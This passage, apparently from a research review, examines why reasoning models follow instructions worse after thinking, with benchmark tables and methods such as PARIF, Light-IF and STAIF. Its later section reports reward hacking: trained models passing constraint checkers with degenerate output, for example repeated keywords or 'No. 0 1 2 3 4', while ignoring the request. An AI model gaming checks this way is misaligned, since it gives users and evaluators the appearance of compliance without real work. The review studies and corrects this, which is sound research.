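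To explain the loss, Li and colleagues measured constraint attention. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, and these weights add up to one. They had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated a constraint, then averaged the weight on those words over the tokens of the answer. For two small models, the average was usually lower after thinking, and it fell further when thinking had made compliance worse.

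The general fall in attention is close to inevitable, because a chain of thought adds hundreds of tokens that share the same total attention weight. Each word of the prompt should therefore get less, even if the model uses the constraint just as well. The larger fall in the failed cases is better evidence, but it is a correlation. A model that has drifted towards other content will attend less to the constraint and break it more often, and the lower attention need not be the cause.

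A further experiment gives more direct evidence of unused ability. After the model had thought and answered, the researchers asked it to check its answer against every constraint and revise it if necessary. These are the IFEval scores for five of the models, counted by instruction with loose scoring:

| Model | Direct answer | Thinking first | Thinking, then a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
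| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 49.0 | 40.7 | 34.9 |

The share of instructions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed was almost 11 points higher with the check than when it answered directly. The model could evidently meet those constraints but missed them on its first attempt. The smallest model got worse, probably because it couldn't judge its own answers. The check also lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench, so asking a model to review its work doesn't reliably improve instruction following.

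### Switching built-in thinking on and off

Chat models like Llama never had a trained thinking mode, so prompting them to think is weak evidence about finished reasoning models. Qwen3 allows a better comparison because its thinking mode can be switched on and off. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models on IFEval in both modes, with the same weights and user prompts, and removed the chain of thought before scoring. The last two columns show the percentage of prompts that thinking changed from fail to pass and from pass to fail.

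| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
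| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

Thinking lowered the Qwen3 scores in all five comparisons, though none of the losses is statistically significant on its own in a paired test. Qwen3-14B lost only about half a point, so the 48-point gap Huan and colleagues measured between its two modes very likely came from their setup. Senthil Kumar, like Huan and colleagues, always had the models choose the most likely next token, which may explain why thinking slightly lowered Qwen3-32B's score here but not in the Qwen team's tests.

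The averages combine larger changes in opposite directions. Thinking raised scores on five types of constraint that involve the whole response, such as total word count or how often a letter appears. It lowered scores on nine types that one wrong token can break, such as avoiding commas, ending with an exact phrase or staying in one language. Senthil Kumar calls these groups Planning and Precision. The groups came from the Qwen3 results, so they were bound to fit them, but the Hunyuan models showed the same pattern. Thinking raised their Planning scores by 11 to 20 points and lowered their Precision scores by 5 to 10, although most of the Hunyuan models improved overall.

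If models drop the instructions that get in the way of the answer, word limits should suffer before closing phrases do, as explained earlier. Thinking had the opposite effect. This is only indirect evidence about what outcome rewards select for, because IFEval's tasks are mostly writing rather than mathematics, and some of its word counts are minimums, which longer answers meet more easily.

Part of the Precision loss comes from longer answers, which give a model more chances to include a comma by mistake. Across the Qwen3 models, Precision compliance fell by 8.5 points overall, but by only about 2 points among pairs of answers with similar lengths. That comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the answer most, so it probably overstates how much of the loss length explains.

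Senthil Kumar also tried to undo failures with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. When a model met a Precision constraint without thinking but broke it with thinking, Senthil Kumar took the activations of one component at one layer as the model read the prompt without thinking, copied them into the thinking run, and let the model respond again. In 52% of these failures, at least one such patch restored compliance. Patching in the other direction restored compliance in 31% of Planning failures. Senthil Kumar suggests that the information needed for Precision is often recoverable from how the model encodes the prompt.

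This interpretation has a problem. In a model like Qwen3, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The two prompts are identical up to the empty thinking block that turns thinking off, and the experiment copied activations only for the identical part. The copied activations should therefore equal the ones they replaced, apart from rounding. This would explain why the choice of layer or component made almost no difference. The restored cases probably show that a rerun with tiny numerical differences, or slightly different software, can change whether a response passes. If so, many of the 10% to 20% of Qwen3 prompts that changed outcome were borderline, and thinking may not have caused the change.

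Thinking can also help a model follow an instruction hierarchy, a rule that says whose instruction takes priority when instructions conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 12 sizes of Qwen model on prompts with conflicting instructions. When the prompt stated the rule, thinking made the models follow it more often at nine of the 12 sizes, and the rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rose from 76% to 95%. But thinking had no consistent effect on whether models obeyed the system message, which is where operators usually put their rules. The sampling settings also differed between thinking and non-thinking modes, so thinking may not account for the whole change.

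The results for harmful requests are less encouraging. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that thinking raised the share of unsafe answers by 2 to 9 percentage points at four sizes of Qwen3, although the increase for the 8B model may be due to chance. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that thinking changed the outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and that a simple classifier could largely predict refusals from the model's activations before thinking began. Since those refusals are mostly determined once the model has read the prompt, the length of the chain of thought can't be their main cause.

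### Longer chains of thought

Fu and colleagues grouped responses by chain-of-thought length and found that compliance fell as length increased in all three models for which they show results. Problem difficulty could explain this pattern, since harder problems require longer chains and models comply less often on them. Qwen3-32B, for example, met every constraint on 73% of the GSM8K problems and 18% of the harder AIME problems.

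Li and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by comparing each response with the same model's direct answer to the same prompt. They found almost no relationship between the length of the thinking and its effect on compliance. On IFEval the correlations ranged from −0.18 to +0.15. The two most negative, −0.18 and −0.16, were for the two R1-distilled models, which had learned to write long chains of thought. Length may therefore matter a little for such models, but the correlation was only −0.07 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also has a built-in thinking mode.

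Fu and colleagues tested length directly by forcing a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model to keep thinking. Each time it tried to stop, they added the word "Wait". As they increased the number of these extensions from two to eight, the share of constraints the model met fell steadily. The weights and the problems stayed the same, so the extensions must have caused the decline. But the test covered one small model and 90 easy problems, and repeatedly prompting a model to reconsider a finished solution may make it go wrong for reasons other than length.

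### Moving the instruction closer to the answer

Fu and colleagues tested whether an instruction weakens with distance from the answer by adding "Wait" at the end of the chain of thought and then repeating the constraint. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, hard accuracy rose from 17.14% to 21.66% and correctness fell from 31.67% to 22.38%.

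Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 65 more prompts, so forgetting can't explain those failures. This supports the view that the weakening is temporary, because training a model to use an ability it already has is easier than teaching it a new one.

Reopening a finished chain of thought may explain much of the fall in correctness. The paper instead treats the fall as confirmation of an inherent trade-off, which would support the strong structural view. But in the third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, correctness fell from 51.90% to 30.00% while the share of constraints met rose by less than one point. With so little gain in compliance, the interruption itself must have caused most of that loss, and it probably caused some of the loss in the other two models. A control run could repeat a neutral sentence of the same length instead of the constraint. Any further loss of accuracy when the constraint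 is repeated would then be due to the constraint.

The trade may still be worthwhile for an operator. If correctness and compliance are unrelated, the share of Qwen3-32B's responses that are both correct and compliant would rise from 31% to 38%. For the distilled model, it would fall slightly, from 5.4% to 4.8%.

Other researchers got similar gains by placing the reminder at the start of the chain of thought, the point farthest from the answer. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that writes the constraint there in the first person, such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." IFEval scores rose by 3.0 to 6.7 points in four reasoning models. Adding text at the start worked better than adding it at the end of the chain or at turning points within it, which suggests that distance from the answer is not the main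 problem.

Repeating the constraints may matter more than where they are placed. The 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation scored 6.7 points higher with the first-person sentence than with the plain prompt, but only 1.9 points higher than with a prompt that restated the constraints. Restating them in the prompt therefore gave most of the improvement without changing the chain of thought. The method also helped this model ignore stray instructions planted in a document it was working on, raising the share it ignored from 35% to 50%. When there were no stray instructions, it did its main task as well as before.

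*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a larger improvement from a method that adds linking constraints where a model overlooks a requirement or treats two requirements as contradictory. The method cut violations by 39% compared with standard prompting, without retraining or any loss on standard reasoning benchmarks. The lack of a loss is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model whose weights haven't changed should score the same on problems that have no constraints to link.

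### Lazy reasoning

In *Light-IF*, Wang, Wen and colleagues blame instruction-following failures on the content of the chain of thought rather than its length. They use the term "lazy reasoning" for when a model restates its instructions but never checks whether it has followed them.

In their example, Qwen3-32B had to write an article of exactly ten sentences in which the third word of the fourth sentence was "light" or "lights". Its chain of thought listed the requirements and included a reminder to check them, but contained no draft to check. A model that Wang and colleagues had trained on such tasks wrote out its sentences and counted the words. The count showed that "lights" was the fourth word in "under the neon lights", so the model rewrote the sentence.

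On the distance account, any extra thinking should weaken an instruction, whereas on the lazy-reasoning account, it helps if the model uses it to work on the constraints. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for meeting constraints, its responses first got shorter, then grew longer as compliance improved. This shows that long chains and good compliance can go together, but not that length was necessary, because the reward also favoured longer compliant responses. Forced extensions on MathIF fit either account, because a model told to wait after solving a mathematics problem will probably recheck the mathematics and not the word count.

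Lazy reasoning also explains why an explicit check helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so much, and why a reminder works at the start of a chain, where it can affect everything the model plans. If it is the main cause, the weak structural view is right that rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage a model to check anything else. The strong view becomes less plausible, since a model can check a word count and still get the sum right.

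But some failures remain even when a model does check. Senthil Kumar describes Qwen3-4B writing a staff evaluation form in which the letter "i" could appear at most five times. The model went through its planned headings almost letter by letter, miscounted several, and ended the form with a note that the total was five. It hadn't counted the text beneath the headings, and the full form contained 69. A reminder won't fix that, because the model was already considering the rule throughout and still couldn't apply it.

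## Training that rewards instruction following: what it restores and what it costs

Reminders and explicit checks can get a reasoning model to follow instructions it would normally miss. On the transient view, training should be able to make this routine, and on the strong version of that view, it should do so without hurting problem solving. Several groups have tested this by rewarding models for meeting constraints, then measuring both instruction following and reasoning. Instruction following improved every time, and reasoning scores mostly didn't fall, though it is less clear why.

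### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

The language reward that DeepSeek added for R1 is an early case. The base model had learned from both Chinese and English text, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed the two in one chain of thought. The added term is:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

A 1,000-word chain with 50 words in the wrong language earns a language reward of 0.95. If a correct answer earns 1, the language reward can never raise a wrong answer's total above a correct one's. It can still have a strong effect because GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are correct, with eight chains entirely in English and eight 95% in English. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as in a group with eight correct answers and eight wrong ones. Once the model reliably solves a problem, further training on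 it rewards only language consistency.

DeepSeek measured the effect of the language reward with an ablation, an experiment that repeats training with one component removed. The slight performance loss mentioned earlier comes from this experiment, which used a 7-billion-parameter distilled model rather than R1 itself. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the chains of thought increasingly mixed languages as training went on without the reward, but stayed consistent with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek plots these results without stating the numbers.

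The steady decline without the reward fits the weak structural view, which predicts such a decline in anything the reward doesn't measure. If mixing languages had helped the model with mathematics, forbidding it should have lowered the mathematics score, but the score didn't noticeably fall. Drift therefore seems to explain the language mixing in mathematics better than selection does. The coding result is still compatible with a small real conflict.

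### How PARIF rewards constraints and correct answers together

In *PARIF*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller version of the idea on three finished reasoning models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. They built 26,000 prompts by adding constraints to existing questions. Programs check the "hard" constraints, which come from 108 templates for features such as length, keywords, format and opening words. Another language model judges the "soft" constraints, such as tone, against a checklist.

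Stage I uses 16,000 general questions with hard constraints only. The reward for a response is

quality × average over the constraints of (weight × 1 if met, 0 if not)

The weight of a constraint is 1 if none of the model's 16 responses to the prompt meet it, and falls to 0.7 if all of them do. The model therefore gets more reward for meeting constraints it often fails, but is still rewarded for meeting the easy ones.

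The quality term is meant to deter gaming. Without it, a model asked to explain photosynthesis in three bullet points could earn full reward for three meaningless bullet points. A judge, Qwen3-32B, first checks that the response is fluent and uses none of the tricks on a prepared list. If the response fails this check, the reward is zero. Otherwise, the judge rates how well it answers the question, from 0 to 1. The judge sees the question without the constraints, because it might follow them if they were included. Since the formula multiplies quality by compliance, a response that fails to answer the question gets no reward, however many constraints it meets.

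Stage II adds 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one hard constraint, and 5,000 general questions, each with at least one soft constraint. A response now earns reward only if it meets every constraint, and a mathematics response must also reach the known answer. In the earlier example of the 500-word limit, this rule rewarded only correct answers within the limit.

Mu and colleagues also changed GRPO in Stage II, because a model sometimes plans a compliant answer in its chain of thought and then writes something else. Their consistency score is the average probability that the model gives to the words of its answer after that chain. The answer gets the ordinary reward, while the chain gets that reward multiplied by the consistency score. To check that the score measures how well an answer fits its chain, they swapped answers between different chains for the same problem. On AIME 2025,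 this lowered Qwen3-8B's consistency score from 0.92 to 0.75.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency score also measures confidence, but argue that a model can't raise its reward just by becoming confident, since a failed response gets nothing. That is true of failed responses, but when all 16 responses pass, only confidence distinguishes one chain from another, so training favours the more confident ones.

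### What PARIF gained and lost

The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores before training and after each stage. MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, most of them much easier than AIME's. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across 14 subjects. WritingBench scores run from 0 to 10.

| Benchmark | Before | After Stage I | After Stage II |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.7 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| IFBench | 31.0 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
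| AIME 2024 | 74.3 | 68.4 | 74.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.3 | 60.1 | 65.1 |
| MATH-500 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.2 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 51.4 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| WritingBench | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The gains are about three standard errors on IFEval and about two on IFBench, so instruction following very probably did improve. The distilled model, which had more room to improve, rose from 58.0 to 70.7 on IFEval and from 10.9 to 24.5 on IFBench.

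Stage I lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME score by 6.5 points, averaged over the two years. With 16 attempts at each problem, the standard error of that average change is at most about 2.1 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop. The distilled model also scored lower on both years' tests. Mu and colleagues attribute the decline to Stage I training only on general questions. Responses also became shorter during Stage I, and this shortening may have carried over to problems that need long solutions.

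After Stage II, Qwen3-8B's AIME average was one point below its starting value, which is within the noise. The paper reports a 1.6% improvement in general ability, but all of it comes from coding and writing. The average of the other four benchmarks fell by 0.4 points. Most of the coding gain came in Stage I, even though the team had removed programming questions from that stage's training data. They suggest that training the model to follow formats strictly also helped it with coding.

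Mu and colleagues resampled the benchmarks 1,000 times to test how much their conclusion depended on which ones they chose. Qwen3-8B's reasoning score was 1.02 times its starting level, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.05, which is consistent with a small loss, no change or a modest gain. Resampling doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training.

### Removing parts of PARIF

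When Mu and colleagues skipped Stage I and trained Qwen3-8B directly on the Stage II data, it scored 33.3 on IFBench, compared with 39.1 for the full method. One likely reason is that Stage II gives no reward for partial success, so a model that rarely meets every constraint has few rewarded responses to learn from. The shortened version scored 75.6 on AIME 2024, about one point higher than the full method, and 53.6 on LiveCodeBench, about three points lower. Both versions had the same mathematics training, and the full method's extra 16,000 instruction prompts did no obvious lasting damage to reasoning.

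Replacing the consistency score with an ordinary outcome reward in Stage II lowered AIME 2024 from 74.5 to 71.3 and raised IFBench from 39.1 to 40.5. Both differences could be due to chance. The paper reports that the simpler version averages 56.4 over four benchmarks, 3.6 points behind the more complicated algorithm, but the simpler version's four scores average 58.6. The correct gap of 1.3 points makes the case for the more complicated algorithm weaker than the paper suggests.

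The choice of judge made little difference. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct or Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaced Qwen3-32B as the judge, the finished model still scored 37 to 39 on IFBench and 72 to 73 on AIME 2024.

Imitation did much worse. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a far larger Qwen model's responses to the prompts raised its IFBench score to 37.1, nearly as high as with PARIF, but lowered AIME 2024 from 74.3 to 54.0 and AIME 2025 from 67.3 to 52.9. Some of this loss may be the temporary drop that longer fine-tuning can undo. Still, imitating reasoning weakened s1-32B's instruction following, so fine-tuning for either ability can damage the other. This makes it harder to argue that instruction following is uniquely fragile.

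### A reward from the model's own answers

PARIF relies on a judge four times the size of its largest trained model. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid depending on a stronger model. They are a different team from the Ren and colleagues who ran the imitation experiments.

The researchers start with a question and add up to five constraints, one at a time. Suppose the third constraint is to write for a six-year-old. The model's response to the prompt with three constraints becomes an example of meeting that constraint, and its response to the prompt with two becomes an example of failing to. The researchers train a small classifier on such pairs to estimate the probability that a new response meets a given soft constraint. Programs check the hard constraints, and the reward is the average over all of the constraints.

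This labelling assumes that the model follows a constraint when asked, although the training is needed because it often doesn't. The labels still agreed closely with human judgements. The classifier was less accurate than QwQ-32B at ranking responses, but took 0.3 seconds per group, compared with 35.7 for QwQ-32B. The method depends partly on stronger models, since GPT-4o wrote the constraints.

Ren and colleagues trained the same distilled 7-billion-parameter model as Mu's team and got a similar gain. The model's loose IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 71.7, compared with a rise from 63.4 to 74.7 for PARIF. The average over six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed at 52.0, but it combines a gain in formal logic with small losses in mathematics. AIME 2024 fell by 1.3 points and AIME 2025 by 2.7, both within the noise even with 30 attempts per problem. If the losses are real, one possible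 cause is that the team cut off training responses at 8,192 tokens, while the tests allowed about 32,000.

Removing any one part of the method left most of the improvement in place. The IFEval score was still 67.7 without the gradual build-up of constraints and 67.5 without the programs that check hard constraints.

The team also started from a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and taught it to reason by imitating examples of reasoning through constraints. Its IFEval score fell only from 73.9 to 72.3, and RL then raised it to 83.9. Imitation apparently doesn't have to cause a large loss when the examples follow instructions, although this model also learned very little mathematics, and its AIME score never reached 10.

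### Training a model to check its work

Wang and colleagues blamed poor compliance on lazy reasoning. In their training method, Light-IF, they first used RL to get a model to draft answers and check them. They then collected about 2,000 good examples, fine-tuned the original model on them, and ran more RL on easy prompts followed by hard ones.

The reward gives more points for meeting harder constraints. A response earns 0.02 for using a required opening phrase and 0.20 for having an exact number of sentences. It earns an extra 1 for meeting every constraint, so complete success is worth far more than any partial success.

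Qwen3-32B's IFEval score rose from 83.4 to 91.7, and its IFBench score from 36.4 to 56.5. For Qwen3-1.7B, the team tried two sets of fine-tuning examples. One included responses from DeepSeek-R1 and ByteDance's Doubao, and the other came entirely from the small model after its first round of RL. The resulting models scored 85.6 and 83.6 on IFEval, up from 69.7, and both scored about 37 on IFBench. The small model could learn nearly as much from its own best attempts as from those of much larger models, which fits the view that it already had most of the ability but seldom used it.

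The published Light-IF paper gives no mathematics or coding scores. When Mu and colleagues tested a Light-IF version of Qwen3-8B, its score had fallen by 5.8 points on AIME 2024, by 3.5 points on AIME 2025, and from 7.5 to 6.8 on WritingBench. Light-IF's RL reward scores constraints but not content quality, which may explain the weaker writing. Ren and colleagues also leave content quality out of the reward on instruction prompts, and one of their models, an 8-billion-parameter distillation of a later R1, fell from 7.6 to 7.1 on WritingBench. Their other models improved slightly, so leaving out quality doesn't always weaken writing. Writing improved in all three models trained with PARIF, which does score quality.

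PARIF's Stage I suggests that a model can learn to check its work without writing more. Stage I made responses shorter, whereas Light-IF rewards longer compliant responses. A language model judged that Stage I also made reasoning chains more likely to work through the constraints instead of just restating them. In the distilled model, the share of chains that did so on IFEval prompts rose from 74% to 87%.

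### Training preferences and checkable rules separately

In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that soft and hard constraints need different kinds of training. A soft constraint, such as being encouraging, is judged by comparing responses, whereas a program can check a hard one, such as producing valid JSON. Averaging the two into one score obscures how well a response meets each kind of constraint.

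The first stage trains the model to prefer a response that meets all the soft constraints over three worse ones. The worse responses come from prompts that omit half the soft constraints, omit all of them, or reverse their meaning. The second stage uses GRPO, with a reward equal to the share of hard constraints met.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score rose from 69.4 to 87.0 and its IFBench score from 24.4 to 44.2. Either stage alone raised the scores to about 80 and 38. Applying both training methods to all constraints together gave 84.5 and 41.1. Separating the constraints therefore added only about three points on each test, and that difference comes from single runs.

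STAIF is weak evidence about repairing instruction following, because neither of its starting models had gone through long reasoning training. Hong and colleagues also measured mathematics only with GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored 91.6. Such an easy test can miss a serious loss. In PARIF's Stage I, for example, Qwen3-8B lost 6.5 points on AIME but less than one on the easier MATH-500.

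### The four methods side by side

The IFEval column gives strict prompt-level scores, except for Ren and colleagues, who report loose ones. The teams used different test settings, so changes in score are more comparable across teams than the scores themselves.

| Method | Starting model | What earned the reward | IFEval | Change in reasoning scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARIF | Qwen3-8B | Constraints met, multiplied by quality or a correct answer | 83.7 → 89.8 | AIME 2024 +0.2, AIME 2025 −2.2 |
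| PARIF | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | As above | 58.0 → 70.7 | AIME 2024 −0.4, AIME 2025 +3.8 |
| Ren and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average constraint score, with correct answers rewarded on separate problems | 61.7 → 71.7 | AIME 2024 −1.3, AIME 2025 −2.7 |
| Light-IF | Qwen3-32B | Points per constraint, plus 1 for meeting all | 83.4 → 91.7 | Not given |
| Light-IF, tested by Mu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | As above | 83.7 → 89.4 | AIME 2024 −5.8, AIME 2025 −3.5 |
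| STAIF | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Preferred responses, then share of hard constraints met | 69.4 → 87.0 | GSM8K −0.2, MMLU-Pro +0.1 |
| STAIF | Tulu3-8B-SFT | As above | 68.3 → 90.4 | GSM8K +2.6, MMLU-Pro +0.4 |

These gains support the weak transient view about as well as results from small models can. They also go in the same direction as the developers' results for Rufus-Air and Qwen3. Whether the strong view holds depends on the last column.

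### Why the reasoning scores held

Extra reasoning training explains at least part of why reasoning scores hold up after instruction-following training. PARIF lowered AIME scores while it trained on instructions alone and recovered most of the drop once it resumed training on mathematics. Ren and colleagues included 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions in their training data, together about a third of the total, to maintain general abilities. Their flat average therefore reflects both instruction training and further reasoning training.

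However, a decline in mathematics during instruction training doesn't show that mathematics and instruction following conflict. Stage I of PARIF contained no mathematics problems, so the model never had to choose between following a constraint and solving a problem correctly. Its mathematics declined while the reward didn't measure it. On the weak structural view, instruction following declines in the same way during reasoning training. Developers can address this kind of decline by rewarding both abilities at once.

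Instruction training does not always lower reasoning scores. Mu and colleagues tested two rival methods, VerIF and IFDecorator, and say neither team explored how to restore general reasoning. VerIF raised the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score by 14 points, and its AIME scores rose slightly. IFDecorator left Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score almost unchanged and lowered its AIME 2025 score by 2.3 points, though it raised the model's IFEval score by less than two points.

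The choice of constraints also made the task easier. To set a length limit, Mu and colleagues first had a model answer the question freely, then fitted the limit to the length of that answer. They found many of their soft constraints by listing requirements that an unconstrained answer already met. They removed constraints that clashed with the question, and gave each mathematics problem only one constraint, from a list chosen to suit mathematics. Wang and colleagues discarded prompts on which all ten trial responses failed. These are sensible ways to build training data, but they leave out the cases that matter most to the strong structural view, where a rule gets in the way of solving the problem.

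The tests have the same gap, because they measure instruction following mostly on writing and general questions, and reasoning on problems without added constraints. A model could do well on both and still solve fewer problems when an operator limits it to 500 words. None of the four teams uses MathIF, but Mu and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could test those on it without further training.

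The results are therefore evidence that a model can learn to follow ordinary instructions without a large loss of general reasoning ability. They are much weaker evidence about whether following an instruction that gets in the way lowers accuracy on the problem at hand. DeepSeek's language reward, which restricted the reasoning itself, is a closer test of that, and it had only a slight effect.

### The missing comparison: equal compute on reasoning alone

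Adding instructions to a model's training can hold back its reasoning even if its reasoning score stays steady, because the score might otherwise have risen. The distilled R1 models probably had room to improve, since further RL on mathematics raised the smallest one's scores in Fu and colleagues' experiment. When a similar model trains on thousands of mathematics problems alongside instructions and its AIME scores stay flat, it may have missed a gain.

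To measure this, researchers could start three runs from one checkpoint:

- **Full recipe:** the model goes through both PARIF stages.
- **Reasoning only:** the model spends the same total compute on mathematics and coding problems without constraints, and earns reward for correct answers.
- **Short run:** the model gets the same mathematics training as in the full recipe, without constraints, and nothing else.

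None of the four papers reports the reasoning-only run. If the full recipe did worse than that run but matched the short run, instruction training would have used compute without harming reasoning, and the developer could make up the difference by training longer. If the full recipe also did worse than the short run, instruction training would have interfered with learning mathematics, and a lasting gap would support the strong structural view.

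Matching the number of training steps wouldn't match compute. Stage I of PARIF generates 2,560 responses per step, at around 1,000 tokens each. Stage II generates 1,024, at roughly 3,500 to 6,000 tokens each, so each Stage II step produces considerably more text. The full recipe also runs a 32-billion-parameter judge, which the reasoning-only run doesn't need. Researchers should report the comparison both with and without the judge's compute, because a developer has to pay for the judge even though it doesn't directly train the model's mathematical ability.

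The experiment would also need more precise measurements than those in these papers. With 16 attempts at each AIME problem, a two-point difference between models is about the size of the standard error. Using 64 attempts would halve that error, and the researchers should also repeat each run several times. Running MathIF on all three models would also show whether the model trained on instructions solves more problems within the stated limits, even if it solves slightly fewer without them. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this.

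## Instructions that the repair stages did not grade

Gains on rewarded instructions fit both explanations of the loss, so a better test is whether compliance also rises for instructions that no grader checked. It should rise under the strong transient view but not under the weak structural view. Researchers have looked for this transfer in new types of checkable constraint, in requirements that no program can check, and in instructions about the chain of thought.

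### From trained constraints to new ones

Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, also wrote 29 training constraints that do not appear in the benchmark. They added these and IFEval's 25 constraint types to ordinary requests, often several at a time, and used GRPO to reward models for meeting them. One of the models was Tülu 3, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
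|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 (chat version) | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

IFBench scores rose by 15 to 28 points, several standard errors, although training did not reward any IFBench constraint. The models must have learned something that carries over to new constraints.

The training may have taught models particular skills rather than a general tendency to follow instructions. Its constraints were designed to give models practice at things they did badly, such as copying from the prompt, counting and formatting, and IFBench tests the same skills. A model that has learned to count words for a training constraint can also count them for a different constraint in IFBench.

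Transfer was incomplete even between similar constraints. In one experiment, the team trained and tested a model on the same types of constraint with different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. This model did consistently worse than one trained on the test's range, while training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's range, or better. In another experiment, the team kept all 29 new constraints and added varying numbers of IFEval types. Adding more raised the IFEval score but made less difference on IFBench.

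The results also depended on whether the model trained on single messages or conversations. IFBench has a second version in which the user first gets an answer and then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7 on this version after training only on single messages, slightly more than the 68.6 it scored after training on such conversations. Training on conversations helped little on the single-message version, where the model scored 34.7, only 3.4 points above its score before any of this training.

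When IFBench appeared, Qwen3-32B and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. In 2026, Rufus-Air and Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored far higher. Even if none of that rise came from training on similar constraints, the answers might not be better overall, because IFBench's program checks only whether they meet the constraints.

### Passing the check without answering the request

A reward for meeting constraints can teach a model to neglect the request. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a response to a math problem about flower prices repeats the required keywords over and over. They had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the request with the constraint removed, and the ratings were lower after training. Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

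They then added a general reward model, which scores how well a response answers the prompt. If a response earned some reward for its constraints, it gained a point when the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back to 31.6, but IFBench reached only 30, which is 4.5 points above the starting score and within the noise. The run lasted 1,100 steps, and a longer one might have gained more. Still, most of the apparent transfer to new constraints disappeared once the reward also depended on the quality of the answer.

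In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in leading models. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's loose scoring. To measure response quality, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rate from 1 to 10 how well the response answered the request, ignoring the constraints, and averaged the three ratings.

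Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. They could all answer the same requests well without the constraints, so the difference wasn't due to general ability. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation rated 9.33 for quality without the constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed IFBench's check but was rated 2.

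The researchers also compared three pairs of published checkpoints from Olmo 3, another family of open models. The first checkpoint in each pair came after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and the second came after the RL stage that followed. In every pair, the RL checkpoint met more constraints and gave worse answers. This RL stage rewarded other tasks as well as checkable constraints, so the comparison can't show that the constraint reward caused the decline.

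### Separating the effect of the constraint reward

To isolate that reward, Yoon and colleagues trained five models: Tülu 3 8B, plus Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, both with and without thinking. They trained each model twice on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. One run rewarded only the share of constraints met. The other used their correction, CALIF, which also takes some account of whether the response answers the request. The table gives averages over the five models. Its last column counts improvements across 45 comparisons, one for each model on each of nine measures from three other instruction-following benchmarks.

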